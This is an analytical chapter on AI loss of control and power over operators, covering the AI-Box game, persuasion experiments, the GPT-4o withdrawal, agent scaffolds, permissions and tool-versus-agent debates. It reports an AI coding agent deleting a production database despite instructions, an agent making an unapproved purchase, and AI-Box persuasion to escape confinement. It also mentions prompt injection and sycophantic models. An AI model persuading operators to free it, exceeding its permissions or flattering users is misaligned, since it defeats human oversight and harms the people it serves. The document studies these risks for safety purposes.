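In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) criticize the discussion of loss of control for defining the loss without first defining control. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so the question is whether people can still do this, whatever the AI is doing. A court overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence has lost some control even though no AI has gained any. By the working test, nothing has power over the court's operators in this case, which is a reason to distinguish people losing control from an AI having power over them.

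The definitions disagree most clearly about whether control must be gone for good.

| Definition | What people lose | Must the loss be irreversible? |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | Anyone's control over one or more AI systems | Almost, since there must be "no clear path" to regaining it |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 | The same | No, extreme cost is enough |
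| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, 2025 | The ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | No |
| Bounded loss of control | The ability to contain serious harm cheaply | No |
| Strict loss of control | Humanity's future | Yes |
| Chin and colleagues | The ability to set and achieve goals | No, people can lose it in part and regain it in part |
| Power over operators, as used here | The ability to prevent or reverse what they oppose at acceptable cost | No |

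An AI coding system once deleted a company's entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. Read literally, the European definition covers this incident, because the company could not reliably direct the system. Stix and colleagues class the incident as a deviation and argue that the European drafters cannot have meant to include it. They worry that a loose definition would produce false alarms and make people sceptical of the serious cases.

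The worry about false alarms is reasonable, but requiring irreversibility is a poor way to address it. People who regain control after a year, at ruinous expense, still lost it for that year, and they could not have known at the time whether the loss was permanent. Stix and colleagues themselves call loss of control a "creeping problem", and say it may be hard to identify when it happened. Grading losses by severity and duration is a better way to deal with false alarms, because a small loss can then be counted as small.

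The working test also differs from Stix and colleagues' idea of persistence. They compare interrupting a harm to stopping a row of dominoes halfway, without standing the fallen ones back up. The company with the deleted database may find it easy to stop the agent but impossible to recover the data. If the company has a good backup, the agent had no significant power over it. If it has no backup, the agent was able to do ruinous damage that the company could not undo, even though the company could still switch the agent off.

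Chin and colleagues point out that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. Losing control of its servers could ruin a company without noticeably affecting the country. The test for power over operators applies at the level of the people who run the system, where any larger loss of control would probably begin.

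## Whether a system that only produces text can have power

The first premise of the argument against takeover is that a language model only produces text. People interested in AI safety were debating such machines long before capable chatbots existed, because letting a machine talk but not act looked like a simple way to make it safe.

### The machine that only answers questions

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, use the term Oracle AI for a system that acts in the world only by answering questions. They had in mind a system much more intelligent than people, whose goals its makers might have got wrong, and they found that even this limited kind of AI would be hard to control. A companion paper by Armstrong, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, warns that people could fall into traps, be manipulated into granting access or breaking a rule (social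 engineering), or become dependent on the oracle. Armstrong nevertheless considers oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs, which seems right because a system that can act can usually talk as well.

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for predicting that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, kept meeting people who were sure that no machine could talk them into releasing it. He offered to play the machine. The other player, the gatekeeper, had to talk to him over a private text channel for at least two hours and could refuse to release him for any reason or none. If the gatekeeper held out, Yudkowsky would pay $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. Both gatekeepers let him out. According to *AI-Box Experiment*, an online summary, the AI player won three of the five games played in all.

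Nobody else knows what the players said, because the rules allow them to reveal only the outcome. Yudkowsky defends the secrecy by saying that people who read a winning argument would insist it could never have worked on them. He is probably right, but without a transcript, nobody can check whether a real machine could have used the same argument. A player might, for example, have told the gatekeeper that a surprising result would make the public take the dangers of AI seriously, which would not be a reason to release a real machine.

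The rules also deprive the gatekeeper of the most useful defences. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player can say that the week has passed. If the gatekeeper wants to test the machine, the AI player can make up the results. The rules also forbid consulting friends. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* is a post on the forum LessWrong by a player who lost. One reader comments that he would tell a real AI that its argument sounded plausible, then think about it overnight and ask some other smart people.

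The game also favours the gatekeeper because the "AI" is only a person, and a person's failure is weak evidence of what a better persuader could do. The results also depend on who plays. Yudkowsky accepted only opponents who said they could not imagine being persuaded. Tuxedage later wrote a different set of rules in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. Yudkowsky calls his own results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They suggest, unsurprisingly, that people who firmly intend to refuse sometimes give in.

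### From text to effect

Armstrong's three dangers resemble the ways a current model's text has effects. The text may persuade people, give them advice they follow, or contain code they run. Suppose a company runs a chatbot with no tools, and an engineer there decides when to replace the model.

The engineer plans to replace the chatbot next month. She discusses the plan with the chatbot, which gives her several reasons to wait, and she changes her mind. The chatbot has influenced her, but the company can still replace the model if a colleague has to approve her decision or can reopen it later. The influence becomes power only if the company lets her decide alone and nobody else can undo her decision. Her agreement does not rule out power, because the working test counts whatever she would have opposed before the conversation.

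Advice can affect what people do without changing their minds. If an engineer asks a chatbot which of the day's 400 security warnings deserve attention, and reads only the ten it picks, she forms no opinion about the other 390. She can check the selection by reading a random sample of the rest or by comparing it with another tool's. The chatbot gains power over the company if the staff stop checking and their reliance grows, as in Oberman's model, until they can no longer sort the warnings themselves without unacceptable delay.

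Code is the most direct of these routes, because a computer carries out whatever instructions it receives, while a reader can ignore text. Suppose the engineer asks for a short program to delete old log files, pastes the answer into a server and runs it. If one line is wrong, the server may delete the customer records too, even if the chatbot has persuaded no one. This gives the chatbot power only if the company runs code that nobody has properly read or tested, on a machine that holds something it cannot restore. A trial run on a copy of the server would catch the mistake, and a backup would make it reversible. Both precautions are easy for ten lines of code but harder to keep up for ten thousand, especially if a flaw has no visible effect until months later.

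### How well AI systems persuade people

Researchers have measured persuasion much more thoroughly than any game could. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI system without knowing which, and rated it again. Half the conversations lasted more than 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something unrelated to politics.

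The human persuaders had strong incentives and support. In most groups, the top four won prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Some of the debaters later had eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

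| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

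(The last lead comes from a comparison within a single experiment, so the two columns do not add up to the same total in every row.)

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of such claims strongly predicted persuasiveness, and false claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones. Participants were also bad at telling when their partner was making things up.

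In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the same charity raised it by about 7 pence.

The best evidence that these effects fade comes from the same researchers. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, they asked participants to rate the policies again, and 2,782 did. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after the first, and neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably affected how much of it they gave away.

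A brief persuasive effect is reassuring if the persuader needs people to stay convinced, as a political party does between elections, but much less so if one action is enough. The participants who gave money to charity did not get it back when the effect wore off. Similarly, an engineer whom a chatbot talks into deleting the only backup cannot recover it by changing their mind later.

### Why an operator is a different target

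None of this shows that an AI system could turn operators against their own interests. The participants didn't know their partners, had little at stake, and discussed subjects the researchers chose in advance. The AI argued for positions given in its prompt rather than pursuing goals of its own. Persuading someone to view a housing policy more favorably is also far easier than persuading a security team to hand over its passwords.

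Operators have protections that the participants lacked. They can take a week to decide, ask a lawyer, or read the chatbot's conversations with other people. They can ask the same model, in a new conversation, for the best case against its own advice. They can also limit the length and speed of its answers, which removed the AI's lead in the experiment, although few companies would want such a slow assistant. Operators also generally know more about the subject, and the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, against 7.0 for those who knew less).

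On the other hand, operators may talk to the same system every day for years, and Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it. An assistant at work also has a lot of information about the person it is talking to, but it isn't clear how much this helps it persuade them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments with conflicting results. In some, messages tailored to a person's psychology were much more persuasive, while in others tailoring made little difference.

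An AI system with aims of its own may have the most to gain from persuading the people who audit AI systems. Hackenburg and colleagues list auditors among the possible targets, because an auditor who wrongly declares a system safe removes an obstacle for it. Auditors have to read what the system writes, often at great length, and in the experiments a large volume of plausible claims persuaded people. But auditors can also measure what the system does, and a persuasive explanation does not change those measurements.

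### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI reversed its decision to remove a chatbot model because of what the model had come to mean to people. GPT-4o had been the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August and removed it for most users. Thousands of people protested within hours. One user wrote in a Reddit post, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, that the model had helped with anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life". Others cancelled their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*.

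Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English posts on X, from only 381 accounts, that used the hashtag #keep4o in the first nine days. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model, and about 13 percent described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. Many people also resented having the choice taken away, particularly if they were paying for it.

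Within days, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers and said usage would help determine how long it stayed. But in September, according to Wu (2026) in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, the company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of an emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. In a since-deleted post in November, a member of OpenAI's technical staff called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon.

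On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT two weeks later. OpenAI (2026) explained that newer models offered more of the warmth people had missed, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. (This figure probably understates the attachment, because the option had returned only for paying users.) The protests had continued, and Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026, but this time the company went ahead. Business customers kept GPT-4o in their customised chatbots until 3 April, when it left every ChatGPT plan (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). Programmers could still use some versions through OpenAI's software interface, and the company plans to shut down the last of these on 14 January 2027.

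OpenAI had decided to remove GPT-4o but then kept it for about six months. By Dahl's measure, the users had a good deal of power, since the company had shown no sign of restoring the model before they complained and restored it almost at once afterward. By the stricter working test, their power was modest and temporary. OpenAI could have refused in August and lost some subscribers and goodwill. It did refuse in February, when it had less to lose because its replacements were better and fewer people used the old model.

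GPT-4o itself had no power under the working test, because OpenAI remained in control of it throughout. The company could retrain the model, send conversations elsewhere, and finally withdraw it. Nothing in these accounts suggests that GPT-4o had a plan to survive, but the test does not require one. Companies often give in to customers who love a product, as Coca-Cola did when it brought back its old recipe in 1985 after similar protests, but this does not mean the product has power over the company.

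A chatbot talks to its customers, and what it says can affect how they feel about losing it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which makes their attachment a safety problem. This can happen without the model intending it, because if a company trains a model to please people, some of them will want to keep it. Some of what they liked may also outlast the model. OpenAI says complaints about losing GPT-4o directly shaped the personality of two later models.

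The absence of a plan does matter, because it meant GPT-4o did nothing when OpenAI moved emotional conversations to other models and made its newer models friendlier. A system that was trying to stay in service could have used the same conversations to encourage protests, learned which appeals worked, and adapted when OpenAI changed its approach.

### One adviser for a very large number of people

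The protest over GPT-4o was possible because so many people had been talking to the same model. Hundreds of millions of people now use general-purpose chatbots every week, and no human adviser has ever had an audience that large. Human advisers taken together also talk to hundreds of millions of people, but they make different mistakes from one another.

Suppose that a million people ask for advice on how to vote in a referendum, and that each adviser leans one way or the other by a typical amount of $\sigma$. If any two advisers' leans have a correlation of $\rho$, the typical lean of all the advice taken together is:

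$$s = \sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of advisers. Let $\sigma$ be 5 points. If a million advisers lean independently, $\rho$ is 0 and $s$ is 0.005 points, because nearly all the leans cancel out. If one model advises everyone and leans the same way each time, $\rho$ is 1 and $s$ is the full 5 points, however many people ask. Real cases fall in between, because human advisers read the same newspapers and a model gives different answers to differently worded questions. But with a million advisers, even a correlation of 0.01 makes $s$ half a point, a hundred times its value for independent advisers.

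The copies of the model do not have to communicate for this to happen, because the same weights produce the same tendencies in every conversation. In the persuasion experiments, a shift of 1.9 points remained after several months. A shift of that size would hardly matter between two friends, but it could matter in a close election if it moved a large part of the population in the same direction. However, the experiments measured agreement rather than votes, and used models instructed to persuade.

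OpenAI had an accident of this kind in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering and agreeable. The update changed the advice that a great many people were getting, on all sorts of subjects, at about the same time. OpenAI then withdrew it, which corrected the advice just as widely. Nobody could have made that correction if the flattery had come from a million separate people. A widely used model therefore gives its operators unusual influence over the public and an unusual ability to correct mistakes. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that power could shift to the companies that supply persuasive AI, since they decide which positions their models will argue for. That would be a serious problem for everyone else, but the power would belong to the operators, not the model.

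Scale can work against the operators by leading the public to defend a model, and also by making second opinions less independent. Most of the protections described above depend on a second opinion. The engineer's colleague has to approve her decision, the auditor consults an expert, and the company asks its lawyer. If they all consult the same model, or models trained in similar ways on similar text, they may get the same wrong answer and take it for independent agreement. The operators would still have the authority to overrule the model, but no particular reason to use it.

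### What survives of the premise

Producing only text makes it harder for a chatbot to gain power over its operators, because people can refuse to act on the text, check it or wait before it has any further effect. None of the evidence here shows a chatbot overcoming determined operators. But this obstacle prevents the model from gaining power only if its operators keep using those precautions, which takes time and money.

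In a comment on *AI box experiment*, a LessWrong thread, one reader argues that the real problem with keeping an AI in a box is that a less confined AI will probably be more effective, so someone will eventually loosen the restrictions. An AI doesn't have to persuade its operators to release it if they already have a commercial reason to do so.

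## How a model becomes an agent: loops, tools, memory and permissions

The second premise of the argument against takeover is that a language model acts only when prompted. But a person does not have to send the prompts, and an ordinary program can send one every few seconds.

### A loop around the model

Developers turn a model into an agent by writing a scaffold, a program that calls the model repeatedly and carries out the actions it asks for. In outline:

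```
run_agent(task):
    text = instructions + list of tools + task
    repeat:
        reply = model(text)              # one ordinary request
        if reply asks for no action:
            return reply                 # the job is over
        if the action is permitted:
            result = carry_out(action)
        else:
            result = "not permitted"
        text = text + reply + result
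```

The line `reply = model(text)` sends the model a request like the tenant's question about the lease, but the text now also includes a list of tools and a format for using them. The reply may therefore be a line such as "search flights, Lisbon to Vienna, Friday". The model only writes this line, and the scaffold recognises the format, runs the search, adds the results to the text and sends the longer text back. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) describes this cycle in personal agents, and coding agents work in much the same way.

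A person writes the task, and software writes every later prompt. The second premise remains true because each call still needs a prompt, but a prompt no longer means that a person asked for the action. Newport is also right that a model does no computation between requests. In an agent, however, the pause may last a fraction of a second, and the scaffold sends a record of the task and the progress so far with every call.

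The text the model processes grows at every step. If it starts at 2,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000, the hundredth call has 101,000 tokens to process, and the hundred calls together have about 5.2 million, though caching saves much of the computation. A job that lasts for hours would overflow the context window, so scaffolds periodically replace older text with a summary. The loop ends on its own only when a reply contains no request for action, so developers usually add limits on steps, time or spending.

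### Rebooking a trip

Suppose an airline cancels Maria's Thursday evening flight from Lisbon to Vienna, where she has a meeting at noon on Friday. She pastes the airline's message into a plain chatbot and asks what to do. It explains that European rules generally let her choose between a refund and another flight, suggests an early departure on Friday, and drafts a message to her hotel. She looks up the flights, changes the booking and sends the message herself. If she closes the window halfway through, the chatbot does nothing more.

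Now suppose she gives the same task to an agent with access to her mail, her calendar and her airline account.

| Call | What the model asks for | What the scaffold adds to the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the airline's message | Flight cancelled, free rebooking until midnight |
| 2 | Open Friday's calendar | Meeting in Vienna at noon |
| 3 | Search for Friday flights | Two options, landing at 10.40 and 13.15 |
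| 4 | Book the earlier one | Maria's approval, then a confirmation |
| 5 | Find the hotel booking | Arrival due Thursday, no refund |
| 6 | Ask the hotel to hold the room | Message sent |
| 7 | Nothing further | The scaffold shows Maria a report |

Maria wrote one prompt and approved one action. The agent sent the message to the hotel before anyone read it, because this scaffold requires approval only for booking changes. The airline's message also became part of the model's prompt, so text from a stranger could affect what the agent did next. Attackers exploit this by hiding instructions in emails and web pages, a technique called prompt injection.

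Maria could also set the agent to watch her inbox. The cancellation notice would then start the process while she slept, without anyone writing the first prompt.

### What each addition changes

**Tools** bring information in or have effects outside the conversation. A web search only adds text to the prompt, but a tool that sends email or edits files has an effect whether or not anyone reads the model's output. Such tools remove much of the protection that the first premise offered. The broadest tool is a command line, because it lets the model use almost every program on a machine. Tools are standard in late 2026, even in consumer chatbots.

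Lasting memory lets an agent continue a task beyond the context window and lets one day's run affect the next. OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal agent, spread quickly in early 2026 and keeps its memory in ordinary text files. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. On every turn, the scaffold copies the agent's instructions, its personality and notes about its owner into the prompt. Before compressing a long conversation, the scaffold prompts the model to save anything important. The model can edit all of these files, including its own instructions. Memory is now common, but fewer models can rewrite their own instructions.

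The change that matters most for the second premise is the scheduled start:

```
every 30 minutes:
    run_agent("Go through the checklist and deal with what needs attention.")
```

OpenClaw calls this a heartbeat. It gives the model up to 48 chances a day to act without a request from its owner, who sees no message if nothing needs attention. OpenClaw's *Quick decision guide* recommends heartbeats for checking an inbox or a calendar, and fixed schedules for jobs such as a daily 9 a.m. report. A signal from another service can also start a job. Owners can write "standing orders", which give the agent permanent authority over a defined area of work.

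OpenClaw also gives the model a tool for adding jobs to the schedule, so an agent can write prompts for its own future runs. Scheduled starts are a common feature, and Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists similar ones in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Agents that schedule work on their own initiative seem to be much rarer. Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents around the clock and had twenty researchers test them for two weeks. The agents hardly ever used schedules to pursue a goal, and usually asked for detailed instructions, even when their owners had told them to act independently. Bugs in the scheduler may explain part of this, but the researchers saw no change after fixing it. Developers have released stronger models since, so the finding may be out of date.

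Credentials are the passwords and keys that let software act in someone's name. An agent that has them can send messages and place orders that other people's systems will treat as its owner's and act on. Stix and colleagues point out that a system able to manage credentials could widen its own access. They also describe how, in 2025, a journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find the cheapest eggs, and it bought a dozen for $31 without checking with him. OpenAI had trained Operator to ask before buying anything, but such training is a weaker safeguard than a payment system that blocks any purchase the owner hasn't approved.

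Company agents often hold credentials, but agents free to spend money still seem rare. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that American banks block outside agents from making transactions in customers' accounts.

An agent can start other agents if the scaffold offers `run_agent` as a tool. The main agent might split a programming job into ten parts, start an agent for each and merge the results. The number of running copies then no longer depends on how many people make requests. Osmani describes a range from one agent with one task to an orchestrator that takes jobs from a queue and involves a person only when something fails. This is common in programming but much less common elsewhere.

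Agents that talk to one another can pass on instructions, methods and mistakes with no person in between, because one agent's output becomes part of another's prompt. Shapira and colleagues studied agents that shared chat servers and found that some unsafe practices spread between them. Moltbook, a social network for agents, had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of opening, though that figure is a poor guide to how many were active or acting on their own. Contact between agents with different owners is still mostly experimental.

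Ways for a model to learn during use by updating its weights are still being researched, but notes and edited instructions are a partial substitute. An agent that records "the hotel only answers by telephone" will do better the next time it contacts the hotel. Its owner can also delete that line from the file, which is easier than removing a lesson spread across billions of weights.

### The same model in four deployments

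Stix and colleagues propose that governments and companies concentrate on three factors outside the model, because so much depends on what surrounds it. The deployment context is the system's intended use and setting. Affordances are its means of affecting the world, such as a browser or a payment account. Permissions are its authorisations to use those means. For instance, a system might have a social media site as an affordance but have permission only to read posts, not publish them.

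The setting alone is a poor guide to how dangerous a deployment is. Stix and colleagues contrast a military system that transcribes archive documents with one that helps select targets. They classify a deployment as high-stakes if failures would be severe and could spread faster than people can respond. Their examples are critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research.

| Deployment | Context | Affordances | Permissions |
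|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Questions from the public | Text on a screen, often web search | None over accounts or files |
| Coding agent | A programmer's project | Files, a command line, tests, often the internet | In Claude Code, approval for each action by default, which users can turn off |
| Personal agent such as OpenClaw | One person's errands and messages | Email, chat, files, a browser, a command line, a scheduler | Whatever the owner grants, which on the owner's own computer is everything there by default |
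| Agents inside an AI company | Research on new models | Code, experiments, large amounts of computing power, other agents | Broad in research environments, but tighter since July 2026 |

One model can appear in several of these rows. Claude answers questions in a chatbot and runs commands in Claude Code, and Shapira and colleagues used it for two of their OpenClaw agents. So a claim about what "the AI" could do to its operators is incomplete unless it specifies the deployment.

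The three factors also fit the working test for power. Affordances determine what a system could bring about, permissions help operators prevent outcomes they oppose, and context largely determines how hard a failure would be to undo. The same coding agent could have very little power when working on a copy of a project and a great deal on the only machine that holds a hospital's records.

A permission protects operators much better if something outside the model enforces it. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes two such controls in OpenClaw. Owners can run commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment without network access, and an approval manager can hold risky actions until a person allows them. Both controls are optional, and Shapira and colleagues deliberately chose not to restrict tools.

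A system that is allowed to run any code is hardly limited at all. Stix and colleagues observe that such a system can act without its overseer's knowledge. They recommend giving a system only the access its task requires, but concede that every restriction makes it less useful, and that more capable systems might get around the limits or persuade people to grant more access.

### How much autonomy people allow

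METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take skilled people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's estimate of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, close to the longest that METR's tasks could measure. The estimate means that the model completes tasks of that difficulty about half the time, not that it works alone for 16 hours.

In practice people supervise agents much more closely. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined the use of Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026. The median turn, measured from when Claude started working to when it stopped, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns lasted more than about 45 minutes at the peak in early January, up from a threshold of under 25 minutes three months earlier. Between August and December, Claude's success rate on the hardest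 tasks of Anthropic staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them.

People give agents more freedom as they get used to them. New users let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That interpretation is reasonable, but requiring approval lets a person stop an action before it happens, while an interruption often comes afterward. The delay matters little if a programmer can restore the code from an earlier version, but it matters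 a lot if the agent has made a payment or deleted a backup.

Anthropic also had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls by other companies' software. About 73 percent appeared to involve a person in some way. That share was 87 percent on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on complex ones, which have more steps to check. Only 0.8 percent of all the calls, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. These figures are rough because Anthropic could not see everything that happened in its customers' systems.

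Claude also limited its own autonomy. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask a question more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. This is useful, but operators cannot rely on it as they can on an enforced limit, because a model may fail to stop when it is wrong.

The heaviest use is probably inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. OpenAI evidently thinks that leaving a model running is worth the expense, though Smith had thought it would be expensive and pointless. People still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight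 hours, and high-level planning was only a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

OpenAI has also had to reduce agents' freedom. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed for long tasks that was given to some staff. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and OpenAI paused access after failures that its earlier tests had missed. The company later restored limited access, with monitoring of whole runs and more control for users.

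Programmers elsewhere have adopted agents quickly. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Other businesses have been slower. *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (Das and Aryan, 2026) cites a survey of 500 large organisations by the technology company Infosys and the research firm HfS. Only 16 percent had deployed agents throughout the organisation, and almost 60 percent said their most advanced agents did simple, rules-based tasks.

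Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security managers that makes companies look less cautious. In it, 70 percent said they let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier, and only 49 percent could see and audit every action an agent took. The two surveys can both be right, since even a simple, rules-based task may have needed approval before. More worryingly, when managers named their two main controls, defining exactly what an agent may do came last. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio says companies plan to tighten access once they understand an agent better, "but that day rarely comes". His company sells security products, but the explanation is plausible, because restricting a useful agent disrupts work immediately, while nobody sees the accidents it prevents.

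Reuters reports that since the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, some banks have been limiting how long their agents can keep working, keeping passwords from them, and preparing to carry on if they have to shut an agent down. The last precaution matters especially for whether an agent could gain power over its operators, because a bank that can operate without an agent can more easily shut it down.

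### Whether AI would remain a tool

People argued about whether AI would act by itself long before these products existed. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then best known as a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. Both kinds of program can start with the same calculation:

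$$A^{*} = \arg\max_{A} P(A \mid D)$$

Here $D$ is the available data, $A$ is a possible action, $P$ is the quantity the program scores, and $A^{*}$ is the best-scoring action. A tool shows $A^{*}$ to a person and explains it, while an agent carries it out. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores routes and displays the best one. It has no goal that would lead it to trick a driver who prefers another route. He thought that programmers could nearly always separate calculating the best action from carrying it out, and that tool AI should be "our default picture" of how general AI would work.

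*Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, summarizes Yudkowsky's reply that tool AI is harder to build than it sounds and not obviously how people would or should build advanced AI. Part of the difficulty is explaining a plan to the user. A driver can see at a glance what following a route involves, but a plan for curing a disease may have thousands of consequences. To choose which ones to mention, a program needs a good idea of what people care about, and Karnofsky had hoped to avoid the problem of teaching a machine that. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, cites Stuart Armstrong's similar warning that a summary might leave out a plan's main drawback.

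Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, doubted that tools would remain competitive even if they were safe. People use directions because they want to reach their destination, so they will prefer a car that drives them there. Waiting for a person also slows everything down. If people account for a share $h$ of the time a job takes, and the machine's share becomes $k$ times faster, the whole job speeds up by:

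$$S = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/k}$$

With $h$ at one half, a machine that becomes ten times faster makes the job only 1.8 times faster, and no machine can more than double the speed. As the machine improves, its owner gains more by removing the person. Human checks may also lose their value. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as a team, people at first chose most of the moves. Gwern writes that by around 2007, human players' mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games.

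His second argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, look up what it does not know and run experiments. Since it can also choose only to answer, it should never perform worse than a tool, provided it has learned when acting is unhelpful. That condition matters because an agent that deletes a company's database leaves the company worse off than a tool would have, even if the agent was faster on every other day. But the general point holds for programming, where an agent that runs its code and sees the error message can correct a mistake that a chatbot would leave in its answer.

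Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed another alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that people could get everything they wanted from advanced AI through a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service might design a bridge and another check the design. Neither would need long-term aims, and no single agent would have to run the whole system.

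Gwern best predicted the direction AI development would take. About eleven years after Karnofsky's essay, one reader of the LessWrong thread credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing generative AI but thought Gwern's prediction was proving more accurate, because companies were turning language models into agents as fast as they could. The evidence for this is much stronger now. Commercial pressure was the main cause, as Gwern expected. The people who use coding agents most are also the most willing to stop approving each action.

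Karnofsky was right, however, that calculation and action can be separated. They are different lines of code in the scaffold, and a programmer can put a request for approval between them. Claude Code has that request turned on by default, so tool AI has survived as a setting that users gradually turn off. Agents built on language models also differ from what both sides had in mind, because they do not openly calculate a score for every possible action. Another reader of the thread recalled an old thought experiment in which a machine told to fill a cauldron goes to absurd lengths to be sure it is full. He pointed out that a language model would probably just fill the cauldron and stop when asked, although he thought that worries about deception and power-seeking remained valid.

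Drexler's prediction is harder to judge. He described a varied collection of services, whereas a handful of general models now handle most tasks. But companies often deploy those models as he recommended, with a narrow task and limited access. Sharda Tickoo of the security company TrendAI told Das and Aryan that businesses are weighing one "super agent" against several specialised ones, and that splitting the work limits the damage when an agent makes a wrong decision. However, no technical barrier keeps the tasks narrow, since the same model can take on a wider job once someone changes its scaffold.

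Newport thinks people should not build such systems. Das and Aryan quote him as calling it a "really bad idea" to let software carry out a language model's plans automatically, because the model's output is unpredictable. This is a good reason for caution, but in giving it, Newport backs away from the claim that a model on a server cannot do anything.

Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, has made the most developed recent case for building AI as a tool rather than an agent. In 2025, he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for observations, and another would use them to answer questions, giving probabilities rather than confident assertions. The system would have no goals of its own and would not be trained through rewards for completing tasks. Bengio founded a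 non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

Bengio's proposal answers one of Gwern's objections better than Karnofsky's did, because it doesn't require everyone to give up agents; a Scientist AI could check them. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm, and the scaffold would block the action if the estimate was too high. This check would add one condition to the loop and could run much faster than a human reviewer. But the Scientist AI would have to predict the effects of actions well enough to catch a more capable agent, and nobody has shown that a system trained without acting can do this. No widely used agent works this way yet, and companies would have to accept some delays and refusals. The banks' new limits suggest that some would, at least after seeing an accident at another company.

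## Whether a system without desires could seek power

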